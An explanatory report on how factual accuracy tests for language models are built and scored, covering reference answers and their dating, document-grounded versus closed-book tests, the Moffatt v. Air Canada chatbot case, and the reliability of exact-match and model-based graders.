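# Testing language models for factual accuracy: reference answers, questions to decline, and adversarial questions

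## What a factual accuracy test is made of

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes answers to questions. The answers are usually fluent whether or not they are true. A factual accuracy test measures how often they are true. A tester asks the model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with answers that someone has already checked. AI developers run such tests to compare models, and companies run them before releasing a chatbot to customers. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is usually called a "hallucination", but the exact definition varies between tests, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used.

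Every factual accuracy test has five parts: questions, a reference answer for each question, the system under test, a grader and a score. The tester sets the reference answers, which many papers call the ground truth, in advance from a checked source. The grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each of the system's answers agrees with its reference. The score is a number calculated from the grades.

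*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a compact example. It has 1,000 short, obscure questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18 (the answer is 25). They were filtered from the 4,326 questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which were meant to have one indisputable answer each. The models tested had no search or other tools. Another language model, GPT-4.1, followed long written instructions to mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score combined the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted.

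The parts of a test interact, so changing the reference answers can change a model's score. One of the questions was how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference was 8,282, a model answered 8,333, and the grader, which was instructed to require a match to the last significant figure, marked it wrong. Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which made the model's answer correct. When they rewrote the numeric references this way across the set, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model and the questions were the same.

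### A library's help assistant

In an invented example, a public library puts a help assistant on its website and gives it the library's own documents to answer from. Under the rules in those documents, the library lends books for 21 days and DVDs for 7, and borrowers can renew a loan at most twice. The DVD period was 14 days until a revision on 1 March.

A tester might start with these three questions:

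| Question | What the documents contain | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can I keep a DVD? | The rule: 7 days | "Seven days." | "Fourteen days." |
| Do you lend skis? | Nothing about skis | "I can't find anything about skis in the library's information. The front desk will know." | "Yes, for seven days." |
| Since renewals are unlimited, how do I renew a fifth time? | A rule that contradicts the question | "You can renew a loan at most twice, so a fifth renewal isn't possible." | "Log in, open your loans and press Renew." |

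The DVD question is the ordinary kind, and its bad answer is an ordinary error: fourteen days was correct until the end of February.

The ski question is out of scope, meaning that the documents do not answer it. "No, we don't lend skis" would be a bad answer too, since the library may well have skis that the documents don't mention. The assistant should decline to answer, so the reference "answer" describes that behaviour and contains no fact about skis. The test also needs the DVD question, because an assistant that declined everything would pass the ski question but be useless.

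The renewal question has a false premise, meaning that it takes something untrue for granted. The bad answer is wrong because it accepts that premise. This error is hard to catch because every step in the answer might be accurate for a first renewal, and the answer contains no sentence about the renewal limit that a grader could mark false.

### Closed-book and document-grounded tests

In a closed-book test, such as *SimpleQA Verified*, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Such a test would be of little use to the library, because a model's training data probably either omits the library's loan periods or includes only those from before 1 March.

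The library needs a document-grounded test, in which the answer must agree with documents that the system is given or can retrieve. This tests whether the documents support the answer, not whether the answer is true. If the assistant's document store still holds the old page, "fourteen days" is supported but false. A true statement that the model recalls from training, meanwhile, fails a strict version of the test if no document supports it. That strictness is mostly good for a library, because its staff can check a document but not a model's memory.

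*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. It runs the same models through several tests. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. In the document-grounded test, the model gets a document and a request, and its response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response addresses the request. Without that last condition, a model could do well by being vague. A separate search test gives every model the same search engine and compares the models' answers with fixed references.

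Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, ranked in opposite orders on the closed-book and document-grounded tests. On the closed-book test, o3 scored 57% and GPT-5 mini 16%. On the document-grounded test, o3 scored 36% and GPT-5 mini 58%. Within each test, both models were given the same questions. A library that chose between them by closed-book score would therefore get the model that did worse at sticking to documents. GPT-5 mini's low closed-book score partly reflects caution, since it declined about two thirds of the questions. The difference between its two scores doesn't measure how much a document helps, because the tests use different questions and grading.

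### The model and the product around it

The system on the library's website includes more than a model. The operator gives the model standing instructions, a retrieval step adds passages from the document store to the borrower's question, and there may be filters on the output. Any of these can lead to a wrong answer from a model that did well on its own, or a correct answer from one that did badly.

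Access to search can greatly improve a model's score. When Haas and colleagues switched tools on, scores on their difficult closed-book questions became nearly perfect. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as they knew, was after the tested models' training had ended. GPT-5 mini got 37% right without search and 83% with it.

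Having a search tool is not enough. In the same experiment, the accuracy of Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, rose only from 39% to 42%. It searched on just 39 of the 191 questions with usable results, and it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It may have searched so rarely because its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that sentence because of a quirk in the experiment's code. The result therefore doesn't establish that Mistral Small is bad at noticing what it doesn't know. It reflects the combination of model, search tool and instructions, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan say that they compared products. The models were small and already dated when the study came out, so the changes in their scores matter more than the scores themselves.

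The route by which a question reaches the model can also affect accuracy. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions to ChatGPT's public chat page and to the corresponding model through the API, the programming interface that most testers use. With search off, the chat page was 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points less accurate, but the difference was statistically clear on only one of the two question sets. With search on, accuracy fell on both routes, by as much as 8 points, and only 4% of the web pages cited in the answers appeared on both. The questions were about social bias and safety, so the figures don't carry over to other subjects, such as loan periods. But they suggest that a test through the API may not reflect what the public sees, and that search doesn't always help.

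Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) called for attention to shift from the safety of models to the reliability of the whole applications built on them. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two kinds of testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks its outputs. Component testing examines the application's internal parts to find out why an answer went wrong.

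The firm Resaro tested Singapore Airlines' website assistant with 2,800 questions and described the test in *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. Language models wrote about two thirds of the questions, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with misspellings and synonyms added. A language model split each reply and each reference answer into claims, which are single statements that a grader can check alone. A second step checked whether the reference supported every claim in the reply, to catch inventions, and whether the reply included every claim in the reference, to catch omissions. Resaro then checked separately whether the system had retrieved the right documents and whether the reply stuck to them.

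In the library example, the output test would show that the assistant answered "fourteen days". The component test would show whether retrieval fetched the page from before 1 March, in which case someone should delete that page, or whether the model received the current page and still got the answer wrong.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has already dealt with the kind of error that factual accuracy tests are meant to catch, in the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

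Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had "already travelled" could still submit the ticket for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the airline's site, where the policy was that the reduced fare was not available once travel was complete.

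Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back, applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, and did not get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

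Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case is not a proven failure of a language model. That hardly matters for testing. A document-grounded test needed only one question, "Can I apply for the bereavement fare after my trip?", with the reference answer "No", taken from the airline's own page. If a tester had thought to ask the live chatbot that question, it would very likely have exposed the conflict between the chatbot's answer and the page. A closed-book test of the underlying software would have missed the conflict, because the right answer depended on Air Canada's policy, not on general knowledge.

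Air Canada pointed out that its chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A grader that gives an answer credit for citing the right page, even when the answer contradicts that page, applies a more lenient standard than the tribunal did.

### What a result can be used to claim

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, starts with deciding why to run a test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of draft US guidance, also puts defining objectives before running tests. The purpose matters because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.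 People mostly want to make one of three claims: that one model is more accurate than another, that a new version is no worse than the last, or that users will get correct answers at a certain rate.

Comparing two models is the least demanding use of a factual accuracy test. If both models get the same questions and the same grader, many faults in the test do limited damage because they affect both models. When a reference answer is wrong, for example, both models usually lose a point. The questions also don't need to resemble what users ask, as long as the claim is only about which model did better on that kind of question. Cheng and colleagues removed every closed-book question that any of five freely downloadable models could answer. This is a sensible way to separate the scores of strong models, but it means that the top score of 76%, for Gemini 3 Pro, is not an estimate of how often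 that model answers the public's questions correctly.

Comparing a new version with the old one works in much the same way, and Resaro recommends rerunning the test whenever the operator changes something material. For example, the library would keep its questions and run them again after rewriting the assistant's instructions. It would also have to keep the reference answers current, because "fourteen days" could be correct in February and wrong by April. A test that finds no drop in accuracy doesn't prove there was none, particularly if it has only a few dozen questions.

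The claim about users needs by far the most evidence. It depends on the level of the score, so faults that would affect two models about equally no longer cancel out. A lenient grader, for example, makes the score too high. The questions have to resemble what people really ask, in kind and in proportion, and the system tested has to be the one people use, with its actual instructions and documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this external validity, and advises that a test of a customer-facing application should approximate real use in how people phrase their requests and how hard those requests are. If the library's assistant gets 38 out of 40 on questions that the staff wrote, and a rival gets 25, the staff have decent grounds for choosing the assistant over its rival, but they would be rash to advertise it as "95% accurate" on the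 website.

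## Reference answers and verified documents

A reference answer has four parts: a proposition, the source that supports it, the date at which it holds, and the range of answers that count as agreeing with it. The library's entry for the DVD question might look like this:

| Part | "How long can I keep a DVD?" |
|---|---|
| Proposition | The library lends DVDs for 7 days. |
| Source | Lending rules, version of 1 March, section on loan periods |
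| Date | True from 1 March; last checked on 10 April |
| Accepted answers | "7 days" or "a week"; not "14 days" or "one to two weeks" |

The range of accepted answers needs care even when the answer is a number. Haas and colleagues set it for each question, generally requiring an exact match for counts up to 50 and allowing about 1% either way for numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. Loan periods need an exact match, because a borrower who returns a seven-day DVD on the eighth day is late.

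### Hard cases

The library's DVD loan period has changed. Wei and colleagues tried to keep facts that change out of SimpleQA, the question set they published in 2024. Their writers could ask who Meredith's partner was in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not who her partner is now. The library can't exclude such facts because borrowers want the current rule, so its reference answers need a start date and, once a rule changes, an end date.

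Undated reference answers go out of date without anyone noticing. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched five popular factuality tests for questions whose answers can change. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those questions had an outdated reference answer, depending on the test. One test still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong. The percentages are rough, because the current answers used for comparison came from an automatic web search that human reviewers judged accurate about 90% of the time.

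Supplying a document doesn't prevent outdated answers if the document is old. One of the five tests comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that these passages pulled models back towards outdated answers. Version differences can also affect automatic checking. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 37 of the 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected followed a different version of the guidelines.

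Two official documents may also disagree. Suppose a leaflet lets borrowers reserve ten books at once and the lending rules allow twelve. A tester can see the conflict but can't tell which figure is right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules, describes a similar case. One test's reference answer protected $8,200 of a debtor's property from creditors, which was more than the maximum given elsewhere in the same test. The audit showed that the amounts conflicted but didn't determine which was legally correct. The library's conflict is easier to resolve, because whoever is responsible for the lending rules can say which document prevails and have the other corrected. Until then, the question about the reservation limit should be left out of the accuracy score.

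Some rules differ by region. If reservations are free at the town branches but cost money at two branches in the next county, "Does it cost anything to reserve a book?" has no single answer. The tester can name the branch in the question, which makes grading easy. The tester can also leave the question as a borrower would type it, and accept any reply that gives both rules or asks which branch the borrower uses. The second version takes more work to grade, but it catches an assistant that gives everyone the town rule.

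A question can have several right answers even in one place. If borrowers can renew online, by phone or at the desk, the reference answer for "How do I renew?" has to specify whether one method is enough or the reply must list all three. *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tasks, requires a reference answer that is a list to contain every qualifying item and no others. A search that finds no more items doesn't prove that the list is complete, so a document that contains the full list is much better evidence.

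Lists of accepted answers are easy to get wrong. To get reliable references for ambiguous questions, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) started with AmbigQA, an existing dataset that gives an answer for each reading of a question. AmbigQA omitted some valid readings and included some false answers. Like a false answer, a missing reading will lead a grader to mark a correct reply wrong.

The last hard case is a document that is wrong. If someone mistyped the DVD rule as "70 days" and the tester copied it, an assistant that repeated the mistake would get full marks. Comparing the answer with the document could not reveal the error, but someone at the front desk would probably spot it at once.

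For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the researcher Martin Monperrus relied entirely on this kind of first-hand knowledge. He asked language models for his own biography and marked the false statements himself. Thirteen models made none, while others invented awards or put his doctorate in the wrong year. He calls this ground truth perfect, and it would be hard to find a better source on his life. But outsiders can't check all of it, the method covers only one person, and he could still make mistakes when recording the results. The paper reports 29 models in the text but 33 in the full table, and eight errors for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the table.

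### References written by people

Most tests cover subjects that no single person knows completely, so their makers need a procedure for checking answers. SimpleQA's procedure is well documented. A paid writer wrote a question and an answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. ChatGPT checked the question for faults, such as missing units or more than one possible answer, and faulty questions went back to the writer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched, the second person agreed that it had one indisputable answer that would not change, and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

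Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person. The automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong, and they reviewed those 56 by hand. The grader had made 15 mistakes. The third person had answered incompletely in seven cases and misread a source in six. The remaining 28 cases revealed real faults in the test, so they estimated its error rate at about 3%. Ambiguity was a common fault. For example, one question asked about the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another common fault was that reputable sources disagreed, as they did on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

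The 3% figure could easily be too low, because the check finds an error only when the third person gives a different answer. It misses the error if all three people relied on the same mistaken web page.

Haas and colleagues cleaned this set in 2025 to produce *SimpleQA Verified*:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
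| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that three leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

Most questions were cut for reasons other than wrong references. The original set had, for instance, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The review for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 questions, or 12% of those remaining at that stage. Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers without removing the question, and fixed dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. They don't report how many references were wrong, and 145 isn't that number because it includes questions that were merely ambiguous and leaves out the references that they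 repaired.

The 12% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 3%, because by then Haas and colleagues had repeatedly favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will usually "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in a large set of photographs used to test image classifiers. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The size of the effect may differ for text, but the mechanism is the same. Anyone who builds a difficult test by keeping the questions that models fail should recheck the reference answers to those questions.

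### References written by software

Writing questions by hand is slow, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, automated most of the work. Their closed-book test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. They chose authoritative publications as sources, using the most recent versions where possible. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from these texts, then filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results. Each question had to have a single short answer and contain all the context needed to find it. The program also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were difficult enough.

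The program added the missing context to ambiguous questions or deleted them. One draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the revised question specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program deleted another draft that asked how much copper a particular mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound. It also deleted questions about the source rather than its subject, such as when someone last edited a page of software documentation.

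Writing questions from a chosen text ties each reference answer to a source from the beginning, which is an advantage over asking a model to write questions from memory. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing might favour models from the same family. They also don't estimate how many reference answers are wrong, so their error rate can't be compared with SimpleQA's 3%.

A program that generates reference answers can repeat one mistake across many of them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found an example in a test where models calculate tax from supplied rules. Under the rules, one line of the tax form could not go below zero, but the program that produced the reference answers omitted this limit. Adding it changed 27 of the 300 answers, so a model that followed the rules correctly could lose points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found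 that errors in older tests also reappear unchanged in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many variants.

### JSFactCheckBench and the conditions behind a label

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience avoid many hard cases by choosing questions with one short answer. Longer answers to everyday questions contain many claims, and each needs its own reference. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese set of 1,913 such claims. It tests how well models check claims rather than answer questions, but its labels are reference answers in this report's sense. Niwa and colleagues argue that a factuality score depends on which claims the designers choose to check, the conditions under which they judge them, and the sources they accept as evidence.

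Niwa and colleagues took the claims from answers that eleven language models gave to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each claim has a date at which its label holds, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. Each claim also has a label for its importance. For the question of whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim about the charge for the call is a main claim, and one about hospital fees is supplementary. As evidence, they accepted only pages from 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of government bodies, universities and newspapers. They excluded two fact-checking sites, whose articles might already contain the verdict.

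Three people judged each claim using the same set of up to ten pages, and recorded the page and passage they relied on. This cost about $7.50 per claim. Two more people later relabelled 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. But they were given the passage used in the original judgment, so the check didn't test whether a better page would have led to a different label.

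If one person found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found none, that person's judgment stood. This is reasonable, since the other two may have missed the passage. Niwa and colleagues used a riskier rule for claims that something has not happened, for example that Japan's weather agency has not announced a certain heat forecast. They counted such a claim as supported if none of the collected pages mentioned the event. Ten web pages are weak evidence for that, since an event may have happened even if none of them mention it.

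Six models then had to label each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. The score ran from 0 to 1 and gave the three labels equal weight. With only the claim and the deciding passage, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77, so a test that supplied only the right passage would have made them look nearly equal. When they had to find the evidence among up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The four small models scored 0.05 to 0.11 lower when choosing among pages than when reading one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same.

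Adding the original question and the full answer around the claim hurt performance more. The score of one small model, LLM-jp-4, fell from 0.74 to 0.37 even though it still had the deciding passage. It labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the surrounding answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined much less. All six models were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but the difference was statistically clear for only three of them.

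Telling the models the date had a smaller effect, which was clear for three of the six. The date is still necessary, because a label on a claim about a company's current policy has no definite meaning without a date.

### Why wrong references limit the score

If 3% of a test's references are wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully scores about 97%. It loses a point on each wrong reference because its answer is right. More generally, if *a* is the model's true accuracy, *e* is the share of wrong references, and *m* is the chance that a false answer to one of those questions happens to match its wrong reference, then

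measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e* × *m*

The formula assumes that questions with wrong reference answers are as hard for the model as the others. For a perfect model, *a* is 1 and the score is 1 − *e*.

If a test has 1,000 questions and 30 wrong reference answers, a perfectly accurate model scores 970. A model that scores 980 must have given at least 10 of the wrong answers, so it is less accurate despite its higher score. This can easily happen, because a model may have learned the same false fact from the web page the question writer relied on. Scores above 97% therefore can't show which of two models is more accurate. This limit is approximate if some of the faulty questions are ambiguous, because a truthful answer may happen to match the reference.

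Few tests report the highest score that would be meaningful, but *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, does. It estimates the accuracy of its labels at 97.1% and notes that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86%, so label errors were not yet limiting its performance.

When scores are that far from the limit, wrong references harm a ranking less than their number suggests, because they usually affect every model alike. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test about the efficiency of computer programs, researchers corrupted labels at random, and very few pairs of models changed places even with about 15% of the labels wrong. That result is reassuring when errors are random and models differ clearly, but less so near the top, where a few points separate the models and a large share of the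 remaining "errors" are faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that about 75% of models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, were on badly written or mislabelled questions.

Faulty questions can change models' scores much more than their ranking. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and repaired Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been faulty. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that between 2% and 42% of questions in widely used tests were invalid, depending on the test. SimpleQA's 3% is near the low end of that range.

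The library can check its references more thoroughly than this. With 40 questions, one wrong reference lowers a perfect assistant's score by 2.5 points, and the staff can compare every failed answer with the source document in an afternoon. They should also check some of the passes, because an answer that repeats an error in the reference will pass.

### Keeping references tied to document versions

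The library could use the following procedure to keep its references current:

1. Save a dated copy of every document the assistant uses, with an identifier and the date from which its rules apply. A link is not enough, because the page behind it can change.
2. Record in each reference the document's identifier, its version and the exact passage that supports the answer.
3. When a document changes, list every reference that cites it and compare the old passage with the new one. If the rule has changed, one person writes the new reference and another answers the question from the new document without seeing it. If they disagree, the owner of the document decides.
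4. Give the old reference an end date and keep it. "Fourteen days" explains the scores from February, and it's also the wrong answer to watch for if an old page remains in the document store.
5. Whenever the library adds a document, recheck the questions that the assistant should decline. The ski reference cites no passage, so step 3 will never flag it, but a new page about equipment loans could make declining the wrong response.
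6. Recheck all references on a fixed schedule, say every three months, with someone who works at the front desk. Practice sometimes changes before the documents do.
7. Give the whole question set a version number and publish it with every score. Before comparing a new assistant with an old one, run both on the same version.

The last step matters even if every reference is correct. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its original test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, having removed questions that had become too easy. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000 questions, half the original number. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

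## Judging whether an answer agrees with the reference

Once the library has correct reference answers, it has to compare the assistant's replies with them. A member of staff can do this for 40 questions in an hour, but testers with thousands of questions need a program, and the program's mistakes affect the score.

### Exact match and word overlap

The simplest method is exact match. The program accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, apart from capitals and punctuation. Word overlap gives partial credit instead. The usual version, F1, doubles the number of words that the answer and the reference share, then divides by the total number of words in the two. With "7 days" as the reference for the DVD question, the results are:

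| Answer | True? | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 days" | Yes | Pass | 1.00 |
| "A week" | Yes | Fail | 0.00 |
| "You can keep DVDs for 7 days" | Yes | Fail | 0.44 |
| "14 days" | No | Fail | 0.50 |
| "7 days, renewable without limit" | No | Fail | 0.57 |

Both false answers have more word overlap with the reference than two of the three true ones, so no pass mark could separate the true answers from the false ones. Exact match rejects both false answers here, but also two of the true ones. The library's list of accepted answers would allow "a week", but no list can cover every sentence that contains the right answer.

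Exact match can miss most correct answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) counted the correct answers in a very large set of model answers to factual questions. For one type of question, 669 answers matched the reference exactly. A language model judged another 2,887 correct, and a hand check of 135 of those found that 129 were. Exact match therefore found only about a fifth of the correct answers.

Word overlap is better at ranking whole systems than at judging single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions that need local knowledge, several overlap measures ranked systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.85 on text questions. The correlations were probably high because many of the answers were names, which are hard to paraphrase. On *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken questions in Telugu, exact match and word overlap each correlated below 0.5 with human scores, while grades from Google's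 Gemini correlated at 0.86. In one case, both methods gave a score of zero to a correct answer that was more detailed than the reference.

A tester can run exact match first and send only the answers that don't match to a language model. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) did this and got much the same results as when the language model graded everything, at lower cost.

### Grading by a language model

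To use a language model as a grader, the tester gives it the question, the reference answer, the reply and written instructions. For short answers it usually chooses between three grades:

| Grade | When it applies | Reply to "How long can I keep a DVD?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply gives the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it | "A week." |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference, even tentatively | "I think it's 14 days, but please check." |
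| Not attempted | The reply neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it | "I'm not sure. The front desk will know." |

The third grade is there because the last two replies have different consequences. A borrower told "the front desk will know" asks at the front desk, but one told "14 days" returns the DVD a week late.

Some replies, such as "7 or 14 days, depending on the DVD", fit none of the three grades well, so the instructions have to settle those cases in advance. For their closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues added a fourth grade, "unknown", for when the grader can't tell whether the reply and the reference agree. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every reply three times and averaged the results.

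A competent model grader will accept both "a week" and the full sentence. It may also accept "7 days, renewable without limit", even though the library limits renewals. The reference contains only the loan period, which the reply gives correctly, so a grader that follows its instructions has no grounds to reject it. The library could prevent this error by adding the renewal limit to the reference or by giving the grader the lending rules as well.

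Removing the reference would make grading worse. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Graders that have only a reference give low scores to correct answers that it leaves out. Averaging several graders' scores doesn't help if they all make the same error.

### When model graders agree with people

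The usual way to check a grader is to have people grade the same replies and count how often they agree with it. The raw percentage can be misleading. If 90 of 100 replies are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned its usual share of passes and fails at random. For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0, while perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of model graders, recommends reporting a chance-corrected figure such as kappa as the main measure of a grader's reliability.

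Model graders do about as well as people on short answers when there is a reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people graded 400 short answers without seeing the grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and each of them. Half of the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and half from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and there was little sign that Gemini favoured its own answers.

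The choice of grading model also matters little for short answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because two models can make the same mistake.

Agreement is lower when the answer is a list. *ListQA* (2026) found a kappa of 0.793 between human and model grades on 3,313 list items, against 0.735 for a word-overlap measure with a pass mark. The model grader was slightly too strict. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts grade open-ended answers and found a kappa of only 0.649 between the experts and the model grader. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while the model graders relied more on surface similarity to the reference and so shared some of the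 weakness of word overlap.

Judging answers is even harder in law, partly because lawyers disagree with each other. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with a background in German tax law graded the same 20 statements, and their consistency was 0.367 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model grader's scores followed the average human score fairly well, but grading as well as an expert is a low standard when the experts differ this much.

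In *BenGER* (2026), also on German law, the model grader's average score was within 0.01 points of the human average, although human reviewers of the same solution typically differed by 23.9 points. But on a stricter test of whether a model could stand in for an expert, GPT-5.4 mini passed on solutions written by people and failed on those written by language models. Factual accuracy tests grade only model-written answers, so a grader that did well on human writing may need to be checked again on model writing.

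### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, a short formula can correct the error rate. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. The observed rate, meaning the share of all answers flagged, is then

observed rate = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false-alarm rate

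Rearranging gives

true error rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 10% of the library assistant's answers, and staff know that it flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The true error rate is then (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are wrong, and the grader flags 53 of them along with 47 of the 941 right answers. Nearly half of the 100 flags are false alarms, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time.

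Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models and showed that, without it, an imperfect grader makes accurate systems look worse than they are and inaccurate systems look better. With the library's figures, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of the answers are wrong. If fewer are wrong, the measured error rate is too high. The grader's mistakes also shrink the differences between systems, so two assistants whose true error rates are 10 points apart will appear only 8.5 points apart.

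*Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 test of questions about statutes, provides real numbers. People and a model grader both judged GPT-4o's answers, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports how their grades compared:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, and people marked 28.0% wrong. It detected 97% of the errors (27.1 out of 28.0) but also flagged 15% of the right answers (10.8 out of 72.0). It could, for example, reject an answer that was accurate but less specific than the reference. Putting these rates into the formula gives 28% again because they were calculated from the same answers, but they can be used to correct the grader's results for another system. If the grader marked 25% of that system's answers wrong, the corrected figure would be about 12%.

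The correction needs more hand-checking than one might expect. Suppose the library's staff estimated the 90% and 5% from 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the grader then marked 1,000 answers. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate of 0 to about 10%. Checking 400 right answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to between 2.5% and 9%. Checking more wrong answers would barely help, because when most answers are right, almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the hand-checking unevenly for this kind of reason.

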